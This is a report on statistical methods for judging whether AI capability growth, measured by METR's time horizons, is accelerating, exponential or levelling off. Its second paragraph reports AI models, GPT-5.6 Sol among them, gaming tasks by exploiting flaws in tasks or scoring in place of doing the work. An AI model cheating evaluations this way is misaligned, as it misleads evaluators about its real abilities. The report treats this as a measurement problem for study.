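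A single task can change a time-horizon estimate a lot. When METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was still 14.5 hours, METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed it to 8 or 20 hours. METR also recalculated the horizon without the 34 tasks whose contents are public, and it fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks at which Opus 4.6 did unusually well, including one that it always completed and Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR thinks the high scores are legitimate and suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

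Some successes are not legitimate, however, because an AI model can get a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. Metavert reports that in one assessment, METR judged at least 16% of the reviewed successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was an extreme case (METR, 2026). Counting its cheating attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40), discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The choice of scoring rule moves the estimate by 4.6 doublings, more than the width of the Opus 4.6 interval.

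These errors are mostly in the newest models, at the end of the record, where they distort an estimate of curvature most. In the 14-model example, an error of one doubling in the last point changes c by 0.44, about one standard error. The same error in a middle point changes c by 0.27 in the opposite direction. Becker's range of 8 to 20 hours is 1.3 doublings, so if Opus 4.6 were the last point, one task could move c by more than one standard error. If GPT-5.6 Sol were the last point, the treatment of its cheating could move c by more than four standard errors.

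Analysts should give noisy points less weight, but doing so effectively shortens the record. Dropping the last six months of the two-year example would double the standard error of c, to 0.92.

The real remedy is to test models on longer tasks. When METR enlarged its task set, the interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed from 3.5 doublings to 2.1. Going further is expensive, since METR pays at least $50 an hour and timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) presents a new round of evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the added tasks as more open-ended and far longer than the original ones. Such tasks can bracket the abilities of stronger models, but a trend across the old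 and new tasks also includes any difference between the two tests.

### Errors that AI models share

The formula assumes independent errors, which partly cancel out as the number of models grows. METR's errors are partly shared, because the models attempt mostly the same tasks and METR compares them all with the same human times. An error that lengthens all the human times by the same factor moves the whole line up without changing b or c. In this respect, the intervals in the table overstate the uncertainty in the trend.

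In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the estimates of human task times matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

That is reassuring about the slope, but a shared error that varies with task length can bend the curve, and adding more AI models won't average it away. For example, ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, and the public data can't rule this out. Those people would finish the hard tasks sooner than the people who did the easier ones would have, so METR would underestimate the length of the hard tasks and the horizons of recent models. An error that increased evenly with the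 logarithm of task length would mostly change the slope, but one that affected only the longest tasks could hide a real acceleration.

The human completion times are also least reliable for the long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all METR's tasks lack a valid human measurement and rely on an expert's estimate. Among tasks of eight hours or more, 26 out of 31 do. These estimates are rougher than timings. METR found that 80% of them fall within a factor of four of a task's true length.

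METR's change of tasks in January 2026 shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. The time-horizon estimates for two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. With lower estimates for the old models and higher ones for the new, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The two sets of AI models differed slightly, but METR attributes the change mainly to the tasks, which probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

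### Record-setters and release dates

METR is most interested in the frontier, meaning the best AI models available at each date. When it introduced the enlarged set, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because models far from the frontier were unlikely to change the trend. Eleven of the 14 were state of the art.

Choosing record-setters makes sense if the question is what the best AI can do, but it favours lucky measurements. If two AI models are equally good and their measurement errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the higher estimate will be too high by 0.56σ on average. A constant σ would raise the whole curve without changing its shape. But if σ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 doublings near the test's ceiling, the excess grows from 0.28 to 0.5 doublings, and an exponential frontier appears to bend upwards at the end. The same happens if the number of models competing for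 each record grows over time.

A trend line drawn only through record-setting models leaves out models that scored lower. In early 2026, according to Metavert's table of METR's figures, the record time horizon rose from GPT-5.2's 5.9 hours to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and 17.4 for Mythos Preview. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the same month as Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 6.4 hours, and GPT-5.4, a month later, had one of 5.7, though the intervals for both overlap with that of Opus 4.6. The records alone show a steep climb over those months, but adding these two models puts three of the five at about 6 hours.

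The record also has gaps. METR says it has limited capacity and publishes only estimates it can stand behind. Its page gives no horizon for some models, including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7. If METR is least able to stand behind its estimates for the strongest models, those models will be missing from the part of the curve that matters most for judging curvature.

Release dates also add noise, because they depend on companies' schedules as well as on technical progress. At 3 doublings a year, releasing a model two months late puts it half a doubling below the trend, an error as large as σ in the worked example. Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2 and came out two months later. If it had come out four months later, the same increase would have matched the trend.

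The dates are also unevenly spaced. METR's long record has only GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 before 2023, followed by many later models. Suppose a record had 14 models over six years, with releases at the start, after one year and after three, and the other 11 spread over the last two years. The standard error of c would be about the same as with even spacing, but an error of one doubling in the oldest model alone would change c by one standard error. METR has not measured its three oldest models on the enlarged set, partly because the software through which they use tools would need major changes, so their places on the curve come from the old test.

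### Choosing the start date after seeing the data

METR's figures give a doubling time of 196 days for the record from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024, or 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings a year. Each period contains the next, so the same rapid progress among recent models raises all three rates, and the apparent steady acceleration doesn't rest on three separate measurements. The shortest record also gives the noisiest estimate, because at a constant number of models per year, halving the span makes the standard error of the slope 2.8 times as large. METR gives no uncertainty interval for the 89-day figure.

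An analyst can make growth look faster by choosing the latest start date, or slower by choosing 2019. Even an analyst with no preferred result will tend to start the new trend just after a few low points if they look at the chart first, which makes the trend steeper.

Breakpoints have the same problem. foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, sees a faster trend beginning some time in 2024, though less clearly on the 80% chart. *METR Time Horizons* also contrasts recent growth of about 10-fold a year with 3-fold a year before 2024. But The Indian Express places a sharp upward turn at Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, released in late 2025. People who read the chart by eye disagree about the date by a year or more. There may have been two speed-ups, or one, or a single steady bend.

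Searching for the most striking break also raises the risk of a false alarm. If an analyst runs independent checks on ten possible dates, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Checks on the same data overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Formal tests can correct for the search if the analyst discloses it.

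Even a breakpoint fixed in advance needs enough data on both sides. Suppose the doubling time halves from 7 months to 3.5 exactly midway through the two-year example. The slope then changes by 1.7 doublings a year with a standard error of 0.93, just short of two standard errors. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the benchmark WeirdML V2, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models and cautions that this limited the test's power to detect a break.

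### When a longer record helps

Since precision improves so quickly with T, it makes sense to use the longest record available, provided the same a, b and c describe all of it. If the process changed partway through, the extra years make the estimate of c more precise but not more useful.

Suppose that horizons double every 7 months for four years and then every 3.5 months for two years, with no acceleration within either period. A parabola fitted to all six years gives c = 0.21. With seven models a year and σ = 0.5, that is more than seven standard errors from zero, so the growth rate has clearly risen. But the parabola represents the single jump as steady acceleration over all six years, and extrapolating it continues that acceleration. Five years after the data end, it predicts a doubling time of 2.2 months, when the true doubling time would still be 3.5 months. The standard error does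 not account for this error, because it measures only how precisely the data determine c if the parabola is the right curve.

There is good reason to suspect that the process behind AI progress changed in December 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Training AI models to work through problems step by step was a new source of progress. An analyst can avoid mixing the two periods by starting with o1, but METR's measurements on Time Horizon 1.1 end only 16 months later, with Mythos Preview in April 2026. At seven models a year and σ = 0.5, the standard error of c over 16 months is about 1.2. Even if the growth rate had more than tripled over that time, from 1.4 to 4.6 doublings a year, the bend would be only one standard error from a straight line.

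## Statistical tests for a changing growth rate

Forecasters use at least six tests to decide whether a growth rate is rising. The weakest takes a few minutes by hand, while the strongest compares each curve's predictions with data left out of the fit.

### Successive doubling times

The simplest test is to list how long each doubling took and check whether the times are getting shorter. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a commentator's newsletter essay, has a typical example. Artificial computing capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold over the next seven years, and 130-fold over the seven after that, so its doubling time fell from 15.6 months to 13.2 and then to 12.0.

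Each of these doubling times depends on only two measurements. If each measurement has a typical error of half a doubling, as in the middle of METR's range, the growth between them has a typical error of 0.7 doublings. A period with one true doubling could then easily appear to have 0.3 or 1.7, making the apparent doubling time 3.4 or 0.6 times the true one. Short runs of shrinking doubling times are also common by chance. Four evenly spaced measurements of an exponential give three growth rates, which rise in order about 13% of the time if the errors are independent and 17% if they accumulate.

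Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of many points gives a steadier estimate of the growth rate. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) does this for several AI metrics, then converts each slope and its 95% limits into doubling times. The resulting intervals are lopsided. For example, a slope of 2 doublings a year, give or take 1, becomes a doubling time of 6 months with limits of 4 and 12. Comparing two periods by their slopes is therefore better than comparing them by their doubling times.

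Even a large and obvious drop in the doubling time is not enough to determine the type of curve. In *What Next?* (1999), the computer scientist Jim Gray reported that computing performance per dollar doubled every seven years between 1890 and 1960, and every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985. Gray interpreted this as separate growth curves for successive technologies, which would make the history piecewise exponential. The same two doubling times could also come from one continuously accelerating curve.

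### A squared time term

A regression can fit the parabola log₂ x = a + bt + ct², where t is the date, to all the measurements and estimate c with its standard error. By the usual 5% convention, an estimate more than about two standard errors above zero counts as acceleration.

A positive c shows only that the growth rate was higher later in the record than earlier. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), which studies 800 years of small-arms technology, sets out four candidate curves: an exponential, the exponential of a squared term, the exponential of a cubed term, and a double exponential. In the last three, the growth rate rises linearly, quadratically and exponentially with time, respectively. All three would usually produce a positive c, and so would a single jump in the growth rate.

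A more serious problem is that the standard error assumes independent errors. In technology records, a lead or a lag can last for years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, contrast two ways of adding noise to an exponential trend. Writing y for the logarithm of a technology's cost and μ for its average yearly change, they are

y_t = y₀ + μt + e_t

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

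In the first equation, each error e affects only its own year. The second is a random walk with drift, in which every shock n has a permanent effect, so a technology that gets a lucky boost continues from its new level. Across 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

Accumulated random shocks often look like a smooth bend in the data. If we fit a parabola to 20 points from a random walk with constant drift, the estimate of c varies about three times as much as its reported standard error suggests. The usual 5% test then wrongly detects a changed growth rate in roughly half of such records. With a milder correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring errors, fading geometrically with distance, the true standard error in a long record is about twice the reported one, and a 5% test gives a false positive about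 a third of the time. The reported standard errors are too small because ten years affected by the same shock contain much less information than ten independent years.

### Breakpoints and the cost of searching for them

A breakpoint model replaces the steady bend with a corner at date τ:

log y = α + βt for t ≤ τ

log y = α + βt + γ(t − τ) for t > τ

The growth rate is β before the corner at date τ and β + γ after it, so the test is whether γ differs from zero. If τ comes from outside the data, such as from the date of an invention, this is an ordinary regression test. If the analyst tries many dates and reports the best one, the test needs a higher critical value, because the largest of many test statistics is usually much larger than a typical one.

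*Searching for a Break in GNP* (Christiano, 1988) measured how much higher the significance threshold should be when the date of a break is chosen by searching the data. Economists had suggested that the trend in US output changed at some point after the Second World War. Christiano calculated an F statistic for every possible date in 158 quarters of data. The statistic is large when allowing a break at that date greatly improves the fit. The largest value was 6.14, for early 1950. For a date fixed in advance, the textbook 5% threshold is 3.1, and a value as large as 6.14 would arise by chance only about 0.5% of the time.

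Christiano then simulated 1,000 histories with an unbroken trend and ran the same search on each. The largest F statistic exceeded 3.1 in 98% of them, and 6.14 in more than 40%. To keep false alarms at 5%, the threshold had to be 10.2. Searching accounts for only part of the increase, because the simulations gave a threshold of 5.5 even for a date fixed in the middle of the record.

Searching a shorter period reduces false alarms, but the rate can stay well above the nominal level. When Christiano searched only the six years from 1973 to 1978, around the first oil shock, a nominal 5% test still gave false alarms about 20% of the time, even with thresholds that were correct for any single date. Testing just one date can also produce too many false alarms because, as Christiano points out, someone who had already looked at all the data may have suggested that date.

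*Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives general thresholds. For a change in one coefficient, the 5% threshold is 3.79 if the analyst fixes the date of the change at the middle of the record, and 8.68 if the analyst searches the middle 70% of the record for it. The thresholds apply to the squared ratio of the estimated change to its standard error, so searching raises the required change from about two standard errors to about three.

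The table is only a rough guide for growth curves. According to *Structural Breaks*, a set of lecture slides by Hansen (2012), it assumes that the explanatory variables keep the same statistical properties throughout, which calendar time does not. It also gives too many false alarms in small samples. In Hansen's example, a model of US economic growth since 1960, the table implied that a break that large would occur by chance 0.8% of the time. A simulation tailored to the data put the figure at 10.6%.

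Research on global warming shows the combined effect of correlated errors and searching for changes. *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) tests for changes in the warming rate since 1850. When the researchers treated each year's error as independent, their method found several changes after 1970, including an acceleration in 2012. Only one change remained in each temperature record, in the 1960s or early 1970s, after they allowed for correlation between years' errors.

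The warming rate appeared 53% higher after 2012 than before, at 0.029°C a year compared with 0.019°C. But given the noise in the data and the need to search for the date of the change, Beaulieu and colleagues calculated that the rate would have had to more than double for the change to be detectable by 2023. Breaks near the end of a record matter most for a forecast, but they are the hardest to detect because few points follow them. Beaulieu and colleagues also warn that testing only for an increase because the data already seem to show one overstates the significance.

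Besides waiting for more data, analysts can remove known disturbances from the data they have. *How robust is our accelerometer?* (Lenssen, 2026) discusses a newer analysis by Foster and Rahmstorf, who estimated and removed the effects of El Niño, volcanoes and changes in the sun's output. Three different methods detected an acceleration in the adjusted series, though it is still undetectable in the raw series. Lenssen considers the methods generally sound but notes that the tests ignore the uncertainty in the adjustment. An analysis of AI progress could likewise correct for known disturbances, such as a change of test or a delayed release, before fitting any curve.

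### A family of curves that contains the exponential

The Box–Cox family, named after two statisticians, avoids the search for a date. It puts the exponential in the middle of a continuous range of curves:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ) if λ ≠ 0

y(t) = e^(α + βt) if λ = 0

As λ approaches zero, the first formula turns into the second. The growth rate is β·y^(−λ), so as y gets larger, the rate falls if λ is positive, stays constant if λ is zero, and rises if λ is negative. A negative λ gives the hyperbolic equation from the start of this report, with k = −λ. The example in which each doubling takes 10% less time has λ = −0.152. The regression gives an estimate of λ with a confidence interval, and we can reject the exponential if the whole interval is below zero. Changing the unit of y, say from bits to megabits, does not change λ.

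The doubling time at the current growth rate is

T(t) = ln 2 · (1 + λ(α + βt)) / β

The doubling time is linear in t, with slope λ·ln 2. If λ = −0.1, it shrinks by 0.069 years (about 25 days) every year. It reaches zero, and y reaches infinity, at t* = −(α + 1/λ)/β.

*Sub-exponential Growth Dynamics in Complex Systems* (2025) uses positive values in the same transformation to describe how new words and names spread, which is typically slower than exponential. But negative values produce only hyperbolas, which reach infinity at a finite date. Any negative estimate therefore implies such a date, even if the true curve never reaches infinity, as with a double exponential or a one-time increase in the growth rate.

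### Six records of information technology

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, used this family in one of the most thorough attempts to tell these curves apart. Their data came from an earlier collection by Koh and Magee and covered information storage, transmission and computation. Each function had one measure of raw performance and one of performance relative to cost, making six series, five of which went back to the nineteenth century. The storage data, for example, ran from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks, and the computing data from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. Each series included only technologies that outperformed everything before them.

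Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines to the logarithms and treated the growth rates as constant. Nagy and colleagues checked what was left over after those fits and found two problems. The trends were not straight, and the errors were not independent. They therefore fitted the Box–Cox curve with errors whose correlation fades over time:

Cov(ε(t), ε(t′)) = σ²·exp(−|t − t′|/ρ)

Errors separated by a time ρ have a correlation of 0.37, and ρ is estimated from the data. Allowing for this correlation guards against mistaking a drift in the errors for a change in the growth rate. Even so, λ was still negative and statistically significant in all six series, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the plain exponential.

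Each fitted hyperbola implied an end date, but the standard errors were too large for any of the dates to be useful. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) argue in *The singularity as a phase transition* that the process must change by such a date and may change long before it, as world population growth did.

An appendix to the 2011 study offers a possible mechanism. It assumes that an innovation arrives only when the last of the many separate advances it needs is complete, so its arrival date is the latest of many random dates. With some further assumptions about costs, the statistics of such maxima lead to the Box–Cox formula. But the mechanism allows λ to be negative, zero or positive, so it doesn't explain why growth should be hyperbolic.

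Nagy and colleagues also fitted a two-piece exponential and a double exponential to each series. All the curves stayed close together over the historical period and then diverged widely. Likelihood ratio tests, which compare how probable the data are under two models, favoured the two-piece exponential over the plain one in all six series. Those p-values are less reliable than the result for λ, because the breakpoint was estimated from the same data. If the growth rate never changed, there is no breakpoint to estimate, so the standard theory behind the test does not apply.

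### AIC and BIC

To choose between the rivals, Nagy and colleagues used information criteria. A curve with more adjustable parameters nearly always fits better, so these criteria add a penalty for each one:

AIC = 2k − 2·ln L

BIC = k·ln n − 2·ln L

Here k is the number of free parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are under the best-fitting version of the curve. The curve with the lowest score is preferred. BIC has the larger penalty when there are eight or more data points.

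Nagy and colleagues counted four parameters for the plain exponential (two for the line and two for the noise), five for the hyperbola and the double exponential, and six for the two-piece exponential. Compared with the hyperbola, the two-piece exponential had a better BIC in five of the six series, and the double exponential had a worse one in four. But the differences were much too small to rank these three models. So more than a century of data was enough to reject a constant growth rate, but not to establish whether the rate had risen continuously or jumped once.

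AIC and BIC are lenient on short records. With 14 points, an extra parameter adds a penalty of 2 to AIC and 2.64 to BIC. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a parabola has to reduce the sum of squared errors by 13% to beat a straight line on AIC, and by 17% on BIC. When the true curve is exponential, the parabola still wins by chance about 22% of the time on AIC and 16% on BIC. A lower BIC for the parabola is therefore weaker evidence than a significant result at the 5% level, unless the record has about 50 points or more.

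The scores also depend on the noise model, and a model that wrongly treats errors as independent makes an extra bend look better supported than it is. A breakpoint found by searching the data counts as one parameter, although it gives the fit more freedom than an ordinary parameter does. The criteria also rank only the curves the analyst chose to compare, so the best of the eight that Epoch AI compared on AI data can still describe the data poorly.

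### Predicting data that the fit has not used

Nagy and colleagues themselves call fits to past data unreliable even after such penalties. A stronger test is to hide part of the record. The analyst fits each curve to the first ten points, say, and predicts the eleventh and later ones. The next step is to add the eleventh point, refit every curve and predict again, and so on until the record runs out. This is an expanding-window test. The error of each prediction is

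ln(actual value) − ln(predicted value)

and the analyst compares the typical errors of the curves at each forecasting distance. There is no need for a formal penalty, because a curve that has fitted noise will usually forecast badly.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues ran this test in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), comparing six formulas for how costs fall on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. One formula, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted the past well but gave large and erratic forecasting errors, so they dropped it from the comparison as overfitted. Exponential improvement over time came close to the best of the six. But none of the formulas was hyper-exponential in time, so the study doesn't test the 2011 result.

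A simple curve can forecast better than a more complex one even if the simple curve is wrong. Suppose that the true curve is a parabola and the errors are independent. At any forecasting distance, a straight line then misses by some multiple of c, while a fitted parabola misses by an extra amount that is the same multiple of the error in its estimate of c. The parabola therefore forecasts better on average only if the true c is larger than the standard error of its estimate. In the two-year example with 14 AI models, growth rose from 2.1 to 3.9 doublings a year, and c was almost exactly one standard error. With such data, the two curves would forecast about equally well, although the growth rate had nearly doubled. If the exponential forecasts better, the bend may just be too uncertain to be useful yet.

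The starting point of the forecasts can also decide the result. If the latest points lie above a fitted straight line because of a lasting shock, the line's next prediction will be too low. A parabola bends up towards those points, so it will look better even if growth is not accelerating. Farmer and Lafond avoid this by starting each exponential forecast from the last observation and adding the average past growth. Any comparison with a hyper-exponential curve should include that version of the exponential.

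Overlapping windows also yield fewer independent results than they seem to. With 14 points, of which the first fit uses ten, there are only four one-step forecasts, and the fits behind them share most of their data. Farmer and Lafond's series often had only 15 or 20 points, so they pooled 53 technologies. An analyst can't do the same for AI, which has only one history. The test is also much weaker if the analyst chose the curve after seeing the whole record. The cleanest approach is to publish the formula first and test it on data collected afterward.

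Later data partly test the 2011 trends in this way. Muehlhauser and Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, extended Koh and Magee's series for computations per dollar and found that it was still growing exponentially. Hard-drive storage per dollar had grown exponentially for about 30 years, but prices rose after floods in Thailand damaged factories in October 2011 and then stayed comparatively flat. Growth also slowed in two measures outside the six. Processor clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004. Memory chip capacity quadrupled every three years, then doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010.

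*Halfway to the Singularity* reports a larger forecasting error. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had projected accelerating growth in computing per dollar, but by 2023 the actual figure was about a hundredth of his projection. The essay is a weak source, but its claim is consistent with Muehlhauser and Rieber's account, in which growth continued without the extra acceleration.

These comparisons count against extrapolating the hyperbolas, but a few slower years at the end don't overturn the finding that growth rates rose over the twentieth century. Later researchers have mostly gone back to constant rates for forecasting. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) treats long-run progress as a noisy exponential with a different rate for each technology. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge the evidence for faster-than-exponential progress in computing, and suggest that Moore's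 law, which is exponential, may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of 50 years or less.

### A simulation check

Anyone who can run a regression can find out how far to trust one of these tests on a particular record. The method is essentially Christiano's:

1. Fit an exponential to the real record. Keep the real dates, the fitted slope and the leftover errors.
2. Generate 1,000 artificial records from that exponential, with the same dates and realistic noise. The noise should include independent measurement errors, larger for points with wide confidence intervals, and lasting shocks like those in Farmer and Lafond's random walk.
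3. Run the complete analysis on each artificial record, including any search for a breakpoint or choice of start date. Every acceleration it finds is a false alarm.
4. If there are more than 50 false alarms, raise the threshold until only 50 remain, or 5%.
5. Generate 1,000 records from a hyper-exponential curve with a bend of a stated size, add the same kind of noise, and apply the new threshold. Every record in which the test finds no acceleration is a miss.

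The squared-term test with independent errors is a good trial run because its error rates can be calculated in advance. About 5% of the exponential records should show a significant bend, upward or downward, which usually means between 36 and 64 out of 1,000. In the two-year example, where growth rises from 2.1 to 3.9 doublings a year, the test should miss the acceleration about 85% of the time. If the same rise is spread over four years, with 28 models, the test should miss it about 22% of the time.

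The hardest choice is how much of the noise to treat as permanent. Farmer and Lafond found most of their series much too short for the standard tests of whether shocks are permanent, and AI records are shorter still. A careful analyst will therefore repeat the simulation with several mixtures of temporary and permanent noise. If an acceleration is significant only when all the noise is temporary, the evidence for it is weak. The miss rate matters just as much when a test finds no acceleration, because a test that misses 85% of real accelerations provides almost no evidence that growth is exponential.

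## Sigmoid fits and the difficulty of locating a limit

A forecaster who expects AI progress to level off has to show that the growth rate is falling, which is as hard as showing that it is rising. To predict where progress will stop, the forecaster also has to estimate the limit, K, and measurements far below K contain almost no information about it.

### Two limits ten times apart

In logistic growth, the growth rate at level x is r(1 − x/K), where K is the limit and r is the rate when x is far below it. When x is 1% of K, the growth rate is 99% of r, and if K were ten times higher, it would be 99.9%. An analyst would have to measure the growth rate to within 1% to tell these cases apart, but METR's 95% interval for the growth rate of time horizons since 2023 extends about 20% either way.

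Suppose two quantities start at 1 and at first double every 6 months. One has a limit of 1,000 and the other a limit of 10,000.

| Month | Exponential | Limit of 1,000 | Limit of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 16 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 36 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 48 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 60 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 72 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |
| 84 | 16,384 | 943 | 6,210 |

The two sigmoids differ by 0.08 doublings after three years and by 0.3 after four. Both gaps are smaller than the typical error in one of METR's horizons, which is half a doubling or more. Yet after four years, the sigmoid with the lower limit is only a year from its midpoint. The higher limit delays the midpoint by only 20 months, the time that 3.3 more doublings take.

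When a logistic curve that began far below its limit K reaches a value x, it is −log₂(1 − x/K) doublings below the exponential it first followed. This gap is 0.15 doublings at a tenth of the limit and one doubling at half the limit. An analyst who doesn't know the initial growth rate r will miss part of the gap, because a slightly lower r fits the early points almost as well.

All this assumes that the curve is logistic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) replaces the factor 1 − x/K with a more general factor that equals 1 when x is tiny and falls to 0 at the limit, K. In one example this factor is min(1, 2 − 2x/K), which stays at 1 until x reaches half the limit. Growth is purely exponential up to that point, so even an infinite number of perfect measurements from that range would not reveal K. A logistic fit to such data produces an estimate of K only by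 assuming a particular form for the factor, and its apparent certainty is spurious.

*Trying to fit a logistic curve*, by Cook, simulates an easier case, in which the analyst knows that the curve is logistic. Each simulated record had 16 points with random errors of about 5% of the limit. The fitting software failed to find a best curve when the points covered only the first 12% of the climb, and also when they reached the midpoint. With points up to 88% of the limit, its estimates of the limit were between 0.83 and 1.70 times the true value. With points up to 95%, they were between 0.90 and 1.18 times the true value. Cook's errors are the same size along the whole curve, so they obscure the smallest values. Proportional errors like METR's would leave the early points more useful, but mainly for estimating r.

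### What an approaching limit should look like

If a limit is near, the growth rate should fall as the level rises. For a logistic curve, a plot of the growth rate against the level x is a straight line that starts at r and reaches zero at K. An analyst can extend the line to estimate K, but a small error in the growth rate can change the estimate greatly. If growth has slowed to 95% of r, give or take 5 percentage points, the central estimate of K is twenty times the present level, but the range runs from ten times to infinity.

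Even a large slowdown is easy to miss in a short record. In the earlier example of 14 AI models over two years, a growth rate that halved from 4 doublings a year to 2 would produce a bend of only about 1.1 standard errors. Even a confirmed slowdown wouldn't establish a limit, because growth might settle at a lower constant rate.

Early sigmoid fits also tend to underestimate the limit. Sandberg and colleagues found that they usually place the inflection point, where growth on an ordinary axis turns from speeding up to slowing down, close to the present, and the limit at about twice the current level. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Forecasters have announced an imminent peak ever since, while production has kept rising. A paper of July 2020 predicted that the COVID-19 pandemic would peak that October and infect a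 total of 14.12 million people. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the count was at least ten times that.

They suggest that forecasters usually treat an estimate of K made before the inflection point as a lower bound. Independent knowledge of the limit helps much more. For example, a disease can't infect more people than exist, and an engineer may know the top speed of a type of engine. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI.

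### A sigmoid fitted to METR's horizons

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading AI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They concluded that a plateau was at least as well supported as continued exponential growth.

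METR fits its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% miss counts the same for every AI model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so a 20% miss counts over 1,000 times as much for GPT-5, where it is 27 minutes, as for GPT-4, where it is less than one minute. The last few models therefore determine nearly the whole curve. METR's estimates for these models are also the least precise in minutes, because its errors are roughly proportional to the horizon.

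Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. But they chose the sigmoid to minimise that error, and METR did not choose its exponential that way. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and both figures measure fit to past data. Ge and colleagues acknowledge all of this and call the comparison unfair.

They also write that METR had estimated a sigmoid and found its inflection point far in the future. The appendix they cite contains no such date. In it, Kwa and colleagues say that without evidence of levelling off it is "essentially impossible" to predict when or whether a plateau will come. METR now adds that small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". It also calls the logistic a poor fit because growth hasn't slowed, but this is less convincing, since a logistic curve with a distant limit fits just as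 well as an exponential. The problem is that many different limits fit equally well.

Ge and colleagues' other model has a more interesting rationale. It splits an AI model's horizon h into a base component b, from the model's main training, and a reasoning component ρ, from training it to work through problems step by step:

h = γ₁·b·(1 + γ₂·ρ)

Both components are sigmoids in the release date, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and ρ is zero for models without reasoning. Ge and colleagues fitted the successes and failures on individual tasks, so the objection about raw minutes doesn't apply here. The base component passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model appeared, and the reasoning component was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. Because the components multiply, rapid gains in reasoning could keep the total looking exponential even as the base levels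 off.

This model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. METR's original chart can't test the forecast because it ended in May, with Claude Mythos Preview. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR later reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that, as of October 2026, the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This is an acceleration where the model forecasts a plateau, although the estimate concerns one company and tasks that are easy to check.

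Ge and colleagues' stated aim was to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. Their narrower claim about fragility has good support. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four curves for the growth of ability, which is roughly the logarithm of the horizon: a straight line, a parabola, a power law and a saturating curve. All four fit METR's data about equally well and score nearly the same at predicting results left out of the fit. Yet the straight line reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average and the parabola in November 2027, while the saturating curve almost never reaches it.

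### The next AI models and earlier false alarms

A logistic curve reaches half its limit at the inflection point. The simple sigmoid has its inflection point around June 2025, when the leading horizons were roughly two hours on METR's original tasks, so it implies a limit of about four hours. METR had already estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, though with a very wide interval, and Ge and colleagues didn't include that model. Eleven days after the date on their preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which it now puts at about 12 hours.

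METR's switch to a larger set of tasks explains some of the gap. It lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and a similar adjustment would raise the implied limit to about six hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, so that result alone might not refute the fit. The measurement for Mythos Preview is uncertain, but its interval starts at 8.5 hours, above the adjusted limit, so the fit was wrong to place the inflection point in June 2025.

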